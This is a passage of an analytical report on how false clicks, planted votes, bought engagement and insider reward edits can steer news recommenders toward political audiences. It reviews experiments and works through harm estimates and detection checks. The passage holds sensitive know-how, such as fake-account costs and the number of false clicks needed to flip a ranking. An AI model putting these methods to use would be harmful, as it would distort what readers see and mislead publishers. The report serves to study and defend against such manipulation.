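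Two press investigations from early 2023 describe less open interventions. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that Twitter engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after Musk, who owned the company, complained that too few people were seeing them. Forbes reported that TikTok staff could add views to videos they selected, a practice known internally as "heating". According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for 1–2% of all daily views, and some employees had broken the rules by boosting their own accounts or those of people close to them. TikTok acknowledged that its staff promote some videos. Neither investigation showed an insider choosing a political audience, but in both cases the recommendations changed. It remains unproved that the false comments in Romania had that effect.

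An insider could also change the reward the system maximises instead of altering individual scores. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) tested this on a simulated news platform, where changing the reward was enough to make the recommender shift simulated users' political beliefs in a chosen direction. The simulation used no data from real users, so it shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be on real readers.

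An editor's routine promotion of a story on a news site can look much like an abuse of access in the data. If somebody doubles an article's score for one segment of readers, more of those readers see it, some of them click, and the log correctly records every response. An auditor who searched that log for false clicks would find none, and would need a separate log of score changes to discover what had happened.

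## Experiments that planted false votes or bought engagement

The campaigns in South Korea and Romania had no control group, so nobody knows how popular the promoted items would have become without the false signals. Researchers can measure the effect of a false vote by adding one to randomly chosen items and leaving the rest alone. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the false vote caused the difference.

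A false vote can work in two ways. The site's ranking rule may move the item up, so more people see it and some vote for it. The displayed score may also sway readers, regardless of the item's position on the page. A news bandit is vulnerable to the first effect but usually not to the second, because a home page doesn't show readers an article's click rate.

### A random vote on a comment

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a site where users discuss news articles and vote on each other's comments. They cannot name the site for legal reasons, but Aral told MIT News that it works much like Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote.

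Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site listed comments by age, not by score. A false vote therefore couldn't move a comment on the page, so any change in later votes came from readers reacting to the score.

The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to rate it positively, according to Science News' *Online ‘likes’ multiply themselves*. The effect built up, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher than those of untouched comments. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that the final score depends partly on which votes came first. False down-votes had little lasting effect because other readers corrected them.

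The tendency to follow earlier votes, which researchers call herding, varied with the subject of the article. The researchers found clear herding under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but did not detect it under general news. Herding also depended on whether the reader considered the commenter a friend or an enemy. These results show that a false score can influence readers of political stories, but they don't compare supporters of different parties.

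### Random votes on Reddit

Reddit ranks by score, so a false vote can change both what readers see and what they think of it. Between September 2013 and January 2014, Glenski and Weninger ran a program that picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, with equal probability. The program acted either at once or after a delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same with the newest comment under a fast-rising post. Four days later the programs recorded the scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes.

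| Items | Number | Final score after a false up-vote | Final score after a false down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | 101,281 | 25% higher | Little lasting change |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | 11.0% higher | 5.2% lower |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | No clear change in the average | 37.4% lower |

Collins reports in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* that the up-voted posts averaged just over 32 points. One false up-vote therefore raised a post's score by about three points on average, and one false down-vote lowered it by about one and a half. But few posts scored near the average. At least half finished with 2 points or fewer, while a handful reached thousands. A false up-vote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points, but so few posts get that far that this figure is much less certain than the 11% estimate.

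Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain mainly to visibility. Most votes on Reddit are positive, so a post that more people see will usually gain points. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it because readers saw both the higher score and the higher position. Separating their effects would have required hiding the scores from some readers.

The comment results are less reliable. All three treatments were supposed to be equally likely, but 35,704 comments got an up-vote and 28,952 got no vote. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Either the treatments were assigned unevenly or some comments are missing from the data. If comments went missing for reasons related to their scores, the 37.4% figure could be far off. The three groups of posts are almost equal in size, as intended.

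The paper also gives two totals for comments, 96,486 and 128,316. The difference equals the number of down-voted comments, so the larger total probably counts those twice. A program that picks one comment every two minutes also could not have collected 128,316 in five months.

The researchers checked periodically that Reddit hadn't blocked their accounts, and they are certain that it counted all of their roughly 129,000 votes. This is weak evidence of how Reddit would have handled a real campaign, because a campaign's votes would consistently favour one side, a pattern that a filter could look for and that random votes lack.

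The experiment provides almost no evidence about political posts. When Glenski and Weninger compared the ten busiest forums, they left out posts in the politics forum because a program had submitted them. Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2018) studied political content directly in *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting*, boosting both political and non-political threads. Their experiment concerns how visible a thread is on Reddit, not how visible it is to one political camp.

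These experiments provide evidence about people and vote-based ranking, not about the recommenders that sites use now. Reddit itself has also changed: in July 2014 it replaced the vote totals shown to readers with a less exact count of points. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) planted awards, which are visible badges, instead of votes on Reddit posts and comments. Some awards came from an account that looked human and others from an obvious bot, so the design can test whether people discount approval they know is automated.

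### Why readers correct some false signals and follow others

Muchnik and colleagues attribute herding to a mixture of changed opinions and higher turnout, on a site where people tend to vote up anyway. Higher turnout alone could produce much of the difference between the effects of false up-votes and false down-votes.

Readers can correct a false down-vote and amplify a false up-vote without trying to detect manipulation, as an invented example shows. Suppose that out of every 100 people who read a comment, four vote it up and one votes it down, for a score of 3. If a surprisingly high or low score prompts twice as many people to vote, in the same proportions, they add 8 up-votes and 2 down-votes, or 6 points. A comment that started with a false up-vote then ends on 7, and one that started with a false down-vote ends on 5, both above the 3 it would have scored without the false vote. In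 practice, some people will also take a low score as a sign that the comment is bad, which works against this correction.

Readers can correct a false down-vote only if they still see the comment. On the unnamed site, a down-voted comment stayed where it was, so readers still saw it and corrected its score. Reddit by default showed only the top 200 comments under a post, so in a long discussion one down-vote could be enough to drop a comment out of view. Glenski and Weninger think this is probably why down-voted comments did so badly there. If they are right, the two experiments don't contradict each other about how people respond to down-votes.

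A bandit that stops showing an article prevents correction in the same way, and it also gives readers no visible score to react to. A reader who finds a good comment at −1 may upvote it because the score looks unfair, but visitors to a news home page cannot see that an article's estimated click rate is too low. A bandit can correct a falsely promoted article more easily than Reddit can, because it counts each reader who sees the article without clicking as evidence against it. A Reddit user who ignores a post leaves its score unchanged.

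For that reason, an auditor can't apply the 11% or 25% figure to a news bandit. The herding result matters more where a site shows view counts or a "most read" list beside its articles, because readers can then see a false number and choose articles based on it.

### What fake engagement costs and how much of it survives

In the vote experiments, the researchers made the false signals themselves. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has instead tested engagement that anyone can buy, in studies it has run since 2019. In the latest round, from September to November 2025, the centre set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and bought engagement for them (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*).

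The researchers received about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views from 30,011 fake accounts. They report a cost of €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. They give the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the figures may be a mistake, but either way the cost was a few hundred euros.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
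|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the text and the table disagree) |

On average across the seven platforms, half of the accounts were gone, but nearly three quarters of the engagement remained. The gap was clearest on VKontakte, a Russian network that deleted almost every fake account but kept most of their engagement.

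On average, platforms removed about 20% of the accounts in 2021 and 13% in 2024, so the 50% is a real increase, although the set of platforms has changed. Platforms have improved less at removing the engagement itself. In the first test, NATO StratCom COE spent €300 and found four in five of the purchased items still online after four weeks.

Four weeks is also far too long for news. In the 2025 test, about 76% of the orders arrived within three days, down from 96% the year before, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this slowdown as a sign of better defences. For a news ranking, though, the useful measure would be the share of false engagement that a site rejects before it counts towards the ranking.

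In the advertising test, the researchers bought fake comments for their own advertisements and checked after 72 hours. None had appeared on TikTok and fewer than 1% had appeared on Facebook, but Instagram showed more than three times as many as they had ordered. Unless the sellers failed to deliver, TikTok and Facebook were able to block nearly all fake comments on advertisements, while leaving most fake engagement up in another setting.

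Reporting fake accounts to the platforms had little effect. Five days after the researchers reported a sample, no platform had removed more than a quarter of those accounts. TikTok removed the fake activity from the posts that the researchers showed it, but not from the others.

These tests measure how well platforms filter out fake engagement. They don't compare the boosted posts with similar posts left alone, or measure whether the platforms recommended the boosted posts to more people. A platform could keep displaying a fake like but ignore it when ranking posts, so engagement that stays online may not have affected recommendations.

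Fake accounts can also be cheap. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, and people buy and sell these codes. In December 2025 the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks the codes' daily price for more than 500 platforms in every country. Min (2025) reports that verification can cost as little as 8 cents.

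Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp codes also appear to jump before a country's national elections, which suggests demand from influence campaigns, though a shortage of codes would raise prices too.

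In the earlier segment with 50,000 showings of each article, article B needed 1,064 false clicks to overtake article A. If the site accepted one click per phone-verified account, the verification codes would cost about $277 at the average American price and $5,250 at the average Japanese price. A well-funded campaign could afford either sum, but strict rules on SIM cards make the same manipulation 19 times as expensive. The estimate leaves out the work of giving each account a reading history that puts it in the right segment, and it doesn't apply to a site that counts clicks from anonymous visitors.

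### False clicks on a news site's own bandit

None of these experiments fed false clicks to a news site's own bandit, and none compared the effect across political segments. Outsiders would struggle to run such an experiment. In *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations*, Mehta, State and colleagues (2022) argue that it is generally impossible to estimate the true harm from coordinated accounts without a platform's private data. They instead built a simulation of Reddit, basing its users' habits on millions of real posts. It is designed to be run with and without coordinated accounts, to compare how many views the promoted content gets. This isolates the effect of the coordinated accounts, but the simulated users react to a changed ranking only as the model's rules allow.

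A publisher has the private data and could run the offline test with invented clicks described earlier. That test can't show how readers would respond to the changed ranking, because the log holds no clicks on pages that nobody saw. Only a test with real readers could show whether a political segment would ignore a falsely promoted article, which would push it back down the ranking, or click on it and keep it in place.

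## Estimating the political harm from changed exposure

False feedback affects politics in several steps. The site shows an article more or less often, so more or fewer people read it. Some of those readers come to know or believe something different, and a few of them then vote or speak differently. A publisher can measure exposure and reading in its own log, but it has to estimate the effects on beliefs and behavior from experiments elsewhere, most of which changed far more than one article.

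### From extra showings to changed opinions

Suppose a segment has 200,000 daily readers who each visit once, and false feedback raises an article's share of those visits from 5% to 60%. The site now shows the article 120,000 times a day instead of 10,000, an increase of 110,000. If 4% of genuine readers click on it, the article gains 4,400 reads. If a share $e$ of those reads changes somebody's opinion, the number of changed opinions is

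$$200{,}000 \times (0.60-0.05) \times 0.04 \times e = 4{,}400\,e.$$

A publisher can check every number here except $e$, the effect per read. That one is an assumption, because none of the experiments below measured it for a falsely promoted news article. The result depends on it completely:

| Assumed share of reads that change an opinion | Opinions changed per day | Share of the segment |
|---|---|---|
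| 0.1% | 4 | 0.002% |
| 1% | 44 | 0.02% |
| 5% | 220 | 0.11% |

Some of the extra reads can't change the reader's opinion because the reader already agrees with the article. If 60% of the segment supports the party that the article favours, only 1,760 of the 4,400 extra reads come from other readers. The promoted article also displaces another article. If 6% of readers would have clicked on the displaced article, the segment loses 6,600 reads of it and gains 4,400 of the promoted one.

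The effect can even work against the manipulator, because people also respond to things they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. Replies seem to be part of the reason. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people used them to argue with posts they objected to, and the algorithm appeared to learn a lot from them. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein told Gault that he doesn't yet know why. The study was observational.

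Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They found that, compared with a chronological feed, it amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse. A news site's click log doesn't record why somebody clicked, so if a party's opponents open a falsely promoted article in irritation, their clicks help keep it in place, even if reading it hardens them against its message.

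### Experiments on whole feeds

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found effects on opinion from a much larger change in exposure. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic one or a chronological one, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Comparing the two feeds gives the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and of switching it off among the other 3,759.

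| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
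| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

These are differences in percentage points from people who kept their old feed. Chance could explain every number in the right-hand column. The numbers for switching the algorithm on are also imprecise, with a 95% range of 1.8 to 13.0 points for views of Zelensky and ranges that start below 1 point for the other two political opinions. Switching the algorithm on did not measurably change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

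This changed exposure far more than one steered article would. News organisations supplied about 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues examined, but 11% in the algorithmic ones. Political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive to conservative posts, although the sample was too small to confirm this.

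*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that tested only the switch away from the algorithm. The researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change over three months.

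Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people who tried X's algorithm began to follow accounts it had shown them, and would keep seeing those accounts' posts without it. At the end of the experiment, these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. An experiment that only removes the algorithm would miss this kind of effect, because users would already have followed the accounts. But the researchers can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users, perhaps in ways that make them respond more to new content.

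Something similar could happen on a news site. A reader who opens a promoted article adds it to the reading history that the bandit uses as context, and might then follow its columnist. Both could still affect recommendations after the false clicks stop. This is an inference from how such sites work, and none of these experiments tested it.

The evidence that recommenders have strong effects is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see mostly material they agree with.

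*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed a much narrower part of the feed. A language model identified posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension then moved those posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The experiment ran with 1,256 participants during the 2024 US election campaign, with three days of ordinary use followed by seven days of changed feeds.

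Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.48. The intervals around both estimates only just exclude zero. Each change is small on this scale, although Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of the rise in partisan hostility in the United States.

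The paper's numbers also give a rough estimate of the effect per post. Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which around 17 were hostile. Cutting the hostile posts by 91% for a week removed about 107, so each accounted for 0.02 degrees. Increasing them by 23% added about 27, or 0.09 degrees each. These estimates assume that every post counts equally and that the average participant is typical, so they indicate only the scale of the effect. A news article might well have a larger effect than a social media post, but it would need more than 20 times the larger estimate to move its reader by two degrees.

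### What one story on a front page can do

The closest evidence on the effect of a single article comes from Focus Online, a large German news portal. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) recruited about 15,000 Focus Online readers for four experiments and showed them what looked like the normal home page. In the crime experiment, the top story for some readers was a true report that recorded crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row. Others saw an altered version in which it had risen.

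After seeing one story, 68.5% of those shown the true version answered correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those shown the false version. But the two groups gave almost the same answers about how safe they felt after dark and whether the police should be able to use facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap also produced large effects on knowledge and almost none on attitudes or policy preferences.

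The experiment ended as soon as a reader clicked or scrolled, so readers learned all this from a headline and a short summary. The news bandit's 110,000 extra showings may therefore matter too, in addition to the 4,400 extra reads.

But 33 points would be far too high an estimate for a steered article. That figure is the difference between people who saw a true story and people who saw a false one. No group saw neither, so the effect of a true story compared with no story is unknown and probably smaller. The volunteers also knew they were in an experiment and answered the questions immediately, before they could forget. Suppose instead that readers take in the summary on a fifth of showings, and 15% of those readers learn something they would not have learned elsewhere. The 110,000 showings would then inform 3,300 people. Both percentages are assumptions, but the total is 75 times the 44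 changed opinions in the middle row of the table above. A manipulated ranking is therefore likely to affect a political audience's knowledge well before it affects their opinions.

### Whether small effects add up

These experiments give good reason to doubt that a few steered articles could do much political harm by persuasion. To change 1,000 opinions in a day, nearly a quarter of the 4,400 extra reads would have to change the reader's opinion. Seven weeks on a different feed moved no opinion in the table by more than 7.4 points, and a front-page story on Focus Online had about zero effect on attitudes. Readers also get political information from television, friends and other sites, which someone manipulating one bandit does not control. The design of segmented bandits suggests that manipulators can most easily steer what their own supporters see. If so, many of the extra reads will go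 to people who already agree with them.

News also shapes what people talk about, an effect that averages for individual readers can miss. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports 35 experiments run with the cooperation of 48 mostly small American outlets. For each experiment, two to five outlets prepared articles on a subject such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two similar weeks and chose at random which one the articles would appear in.

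In the weeks with the articles, Americans wrote 13,166 more Twitter posts about the policy area, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume or about a tenth of a normal week's. The balance of opinion in those posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the position the articles took. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

This result is compatible with the near-zero effects at Focus Online. People who already agreed with an article may have been more willing to say so that week, which would change the public debate without changing anybody's mind. Politicians and journalists who take that debate for public opinion could still respond to it.

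But the experiment added new reporting for all of an outlet's readers, whereas false clicks only move attention between existing articles, often for one segment of readers. The researchers also mostly chose weeks when they expected little other news. The effect was close to zero by the sixth day, so a manipulator would need to keep sending false clicks to make it last.

Repeated promotion matters most in a close contest. Suppose somebody promotes a new article every day for the last 30 days of a campaign, each article gains 4,400 reads, and 1% of those reads switch a vote from one candidate to the other. If the effects add up without overlapping, 1,320 votes switch. Spread evenly over 100 constituencies, that is about 13 votes in each. But if all the readers are electing the same governor, the switches could overturn a lead of just under 2,640, because each one narrows the lead by two votes.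 With an effect of 0.1% per read, the lead would have to be under 264. No experiment supports either percentage as an effect on votes, and one reader may account for several of the reads.

*Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* also supports the more worried view. It reports that unfamiliar outlets sway people about as much as established ones once people are exposed to them, and that their political influence is limited mainly because people avoid them. A manipulated ranking can put an article in front of people who would not have looked for it, but they still have to click to read it, and in the example 96% don't.

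Ranking can also change what publishers produce. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from rankings which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. Serious harm could then build up over time even if the effect on each reader is small. The commentary does not test this experimentally, but the mechanism could apply to false clicks. If false clicks make one kind of political story seem unusually popular in a segment, a newsroom may commission more of them, and those later articles will reach readers without further manipulation.

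The disagreement therefore depends on whether effects accumulate faster than they fade. For one article on one day, harm through persuasion is very probably negligible. Harm from weeks of steering before a close regional election is harder to rule out, because no experiment has tested anything like it on a news site.

### Harm that needs no persuasion

Some news is useful because readers can act on it. Suppose false feedback cuts an article about a new voter registration deadline from 60% of the segment's visits to 5%. This reverses the first example, so the article gets 110,000 fewer showings and 4,400 fewer reads. If 2% of the people who would have read it still need to register and don't hear of the deadline elsewhere, 88 people may lose their vote. The 2% is also an assumption, but an editor can judge it better than an article's effect on opinion, for instance from official figures on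 how many residents are unregistered.

The 2020 election studies provide some evidence of this kind of harm. Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) reports that in one of them, removing reshared posts from people's feeds reduced their political knowledge. That study removed a whole category of posts, so it does not show how much people lose when one article disappears. Readers of a news site may also see the same story in a newsletter or on television, so exclusive local reporting is the most vulnerable.

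False clicks can also mislead editors. Suppose the site has ten segments of 200,000 readers, and an editor who sees the promoted article's figures moves it to the top of everybody's home page. The site would then show it two million times a day. At a 4% click rate, that means 80,000 reads, 18 times as many as the manipulation added by itself. The article would also reach far beyond the original political audience, and the manipulator would no longer need false clicks to keep it there. How often editors would react this way is unknown, and many would check whether the story deserved the place.

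Finally, readers may trust a publisher less if they learn that somebody manipulated its home page. The evidence for this is indirect. PsyPost's *New study shows local news is vulnerable to partisan attacks* describes research on Republican politicians' criticism of local news. The researchers suggest that local news may be highly trusted largely because politicians have seldom attacked it, and that Democratic criticism would probably lower trust too. Confirmed manipulation would give such critics a true accusation. It could do so even if the false clicks had changed few showings, because the public could not easily check how many.

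### What readers can notice

Suppressing an article is harder to notice than promoting one. When a site shows an article on 60% of a segment's visits, a reader, a rival campaign or one of the newspaper's own journalists may ask why it is there, but people have no such prompt when an article is suppressed. Even someone who suspects suppression may wrongly conclude that nothing has happened, because an article shown on 5% of visits still appears 10,000 times a day and anyone who searches for it by name will find it.

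In the experiment on hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the browser extension had changed their experience of X. About 74% had noticed no effect, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. This suggests that people are bad at detecting a reranked feed, but it doesn't show how many missed a real change, because the 74% includes the control groups, whose feeds had not changed. Participants with reranked feeds also reposted and liked posts at rates that did not differ measurably from the control groups', so a site's operators might not have noticed the change either if they watched only those totals.

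Promotion and suppression also need different estimates. The harm from promoting an opinion piece depends mainly on the effect per read, the least certain number in the calculation. The harm from suppressing practical news depends more on what the article would have told people, which an editor can judge in advance. A publisher can start by listing last month's articles that readers would have been worse off for missing, and counting how often each segment saw them. For each article, the shortfall in showings multiplied by its click rate gives the number of missed reads. Some shortfalls will leave readers just as uninformed without any manipulation, because a bandit that maximises clicks can bury a dull but important article.

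## Detecting false feedback in the click log

When an audience segment sees an article less often than an editor expected, the cause may be false feedback, a dull headline or chance. A publisher can run several checks on its click data to tell these apart, but each check can reveal only some of the routes of access an attacker might use.

### An article's click rate before and after

The simplest check compares an article's latest click rate in a segment with its earlier one. In the suppression example, article A had 60 clicks in 1,000 showings, followed by 1,000 false visits without a click. Readers who click 6% of the time would almost never produce such a run, so the check would catch the false visits.

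The 22 false clicks that lifted article B are harder to spot. If they arrive during B's next 1,000 genuine showings, 40 of which end in a click, B's click rate rises from 4% to 6.1% (62 clicks in 1,022 showings). Each rate comes from only about 1,000 showings, so chance alone would produce a rise this large for about one article in 60.

Garcelon and colleagues suggest this comparison for systems that already have some data on each option. When a system has no such data, they consider one of their own attacks nearly undetectable, because the false rewards look the same from the first showing to the last.

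Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, turn the comparison into a formal test. After every response, the site puts a margin of error around the article's average reward so far. If the resulting ranges have no value in common, a single click rate is unlikely to have produced them all, and the test raises an alarm. For an article with $n$ records in a pool of $N$ articles, the margin is

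$$\beta(n) = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{N(\pi n)^2}{3\delta}\right)},$$

where $\sigma$ is again the noise in the rewards and $\delta$ limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole run. In simulations on context-free bandits, the test easily detected earlier attacks, which push rivals' rewards down sharply.

It would be much less sensitive at news click rates. With 20 articles, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 records and 7.5 after 2,000, so A's fall from 6% to 3% would not be flagged. Comparing the old and new showings directly works better here. Some attacks are built to pass simple tests.

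Both methods assume that an article's click rate stays the same unless somebody interferes, but news loses its appeal within hours. A site should therefore compare each article with others of the same age in the same slot and segment.

### A share of traffic served at random

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) evaluated bandits on data from Yahoo visitors who were shown articles at random. A site can look for manipulation by comparing the bandit's estimates with click rates in the same kind of random traffic. Once the bandit drops article A, its estimate of A's click rate stays at 3%, but visitors in the random share still see A, and the genuine readers among them click on it 6% of the time.

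The gap reaches three times its standard error after about 660 random showings of A. If the segment makes 200,000 visits a day and the site shows an article chosen at random from 20 on 1% of them, A gets 100 random showings a day, and detecting the gap takes almost a week. If the site does this on 5% of visits, detection takes a little over a day.

Fake visitors also add false feedback to the random traffic for as long as they keep coming. After they leave, the random traffic still provides genuine responses to article A, which the bandit no longer collects.

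The site should also compare how often each segment sees an article with how well the article performs in random traffic. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) warns that monitoring reward or regret alone may miss lasting distortions in exposure. If one of ten equal segments gets B instead of A, its click rate falls from 6% to 4%, but the site-wide average falls only from 6% to 5.8%.

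### Reading time and return visits

False clicks are often made without anyone reading the article. *Algorithms and Architecture for Real-time Recommendations at News UK* (2017) describes how developers at News UK, which publishes *The Times*, counted a click as a sign of interest only if the reader spent more than ten seconds on the article, shared it or commented on it.

Many genuine clicks are brief too. *Time Matters* (2024) examined a day of clicks on MSN News and found that about 89% led to more than five seconds of reading. If B's readers behave similarly, about 4 of its 40 genuine clicks will lead to five seconds or less. Adding 22 clicks with no reading raises the total of such short visits to 26 of 62, or 42%. The promotion would therefore be much easier to detect from reading time than from click rates.

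The reading-time cutoff needs care. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (2022) found that nearly 19% of clicks on another system lasted under 15 seconds. One of its rules compares each click with earlier clicks on the same item, which is fairer to short articles. Some reading times are also late or missing. About 5% of MSN's arrived late. News UK estimated reading time from the gap before the reader's next click, so it had no estimate for the last article in a visit.

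Reading time can't reveal suppression, because there is no reading time to measure when a visitor doesn't click. The site can check whether the visitors who ignored the article ever click on anything, and whether they come back. Neither check is conclusive, since many real people only scan the headlines. Return visits also take days to observe, so they are more useful for judging whether accounts are genuine than for reversing an article's suppression.

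### Accounts that act together

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) explains that researchers studying social media look for accounts that post identical text, share the same links or act at the same times. A click log contains no text, so a news site must rely mainly on timing, registration details and which articles each account opened. Clustering software can search these data for unusually dense groups, an approach that *Robust Recommender System* (2023) surveys. According to *Attentional DoS* (2026), some newer methods measure how closely accounts coordinate instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. This suits news sites because real readers also act together to some extent.

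Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, built a check for dishonest users into a contextual bandit. It groups users with similar tastes and flags anyone whose responses differ too much from the group's estimated preferences. Accuracy is measured as the chance that the method ranks a dishonest user as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. The final score was about 0.85 on artificial data and film ratings, 0.84 on Amazon reviews, and only 0.63 on Yelp reviews, the one dataset with true labels for dishonest users.

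The method also needed a lot of data. Dishonest users falsified their feedback only in the first 20,000 of a million rounds. In the film test, the score was still 0.65 after 200,000 rounds, or about 200 responses per user. Most news articles would be out of date by then.

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that bots can use language models to write naturally and interact with real people, and proposes looking for changes in an account's behaviour. This could help expose a stolen account, though real readers also change their habits before an election.

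Checks on individual accounts can miss false activity when the accounts belong to real people. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) found gaming apps that made users' accounts engage with content without the users' knowledge. The shared app links these accounts.

Even a confirmed network may not be political. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X. X had suspended about 97% of them by the time of the check. Most of their activity was commercial, and political claims made up 0.038% of their posts.

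Platforms publish large removal totals, but it is hard to tell from them how quickly detection works. Reddit revokes close to two million inauthentic votes a day and uses language models to find subtle coordination, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. PPC Land explains that Reddit removes these votes from the public tally after they are cast. TikTok reported more removals of fake engagement around European elections in the first half of 2025. *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) attributes this to better detection, but an increase in fake engagement could also have contributed.

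TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, objects that such totals do not show how many people saw the promoted posts before the accounts were removed, or how long a network went unnoticed. One network of only six accounts had nearly 493,000 followers. A publisher should therefore record how many showings each batch of false feedback changed and how long the batch went undetected.

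### Readers outside the target group

An attack aimed at one group can change what others see, as it did for half of Yahoo's readers in one test. Ma and colleagues suggest using this spillover to detect attacks. After an update, the site can sample 1,000 visitors' contexts at random and count how many would get a different article than before. This estimates the share of visitors whose recommendation changed to within about three percentage points.

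Updates from genuine clicks change recommendations too, so operators need to know what share of recommendations normally changes. It is more suspicious when one article replaces many others among readers who have little in common, although a major story can have the same effect. Spillover between segments tends to shrink as the site describes readers in more detail, and it disappears if each segment has its own bandit.

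### When someone has edited the log

An insider or intruder who edits stored rewards can make the click log look normal. Evidence then has to come from records that this person cannot change.

The site can send each record to a second system, run by different administrators, as soon as the response arrives. Before each retraining, the site compares the two copies. A difference means that someone edited one of them or a technical fault occurred. Access records can then help show who wrote to the reward table and when.

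Comparing the click log with web server data can also reveal false clicks. When a reader clicks, the browser requests the article's page, so every click should have a matching request. One of the Yahoo attacks succeeded with nine false clicks, and the rise in the click rate could have looked like chance variation, but none of the nine would have had a matching request. Even if technical faults left 2% of genuine clicks without one, an article with a dozen genuine clicks would usually have no unmatched clicks.

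Erased clicks are harder to find, because an article request with no matching click in the log may come from a search engine or newsletter. A site can distinguish these visits from home-page clicks by adding a code for the slot to every home-page link.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new click rates | Fake accounts or an interceptor, if the article already has a genuine record | False feedback from the first showing; edits to both old and new records |
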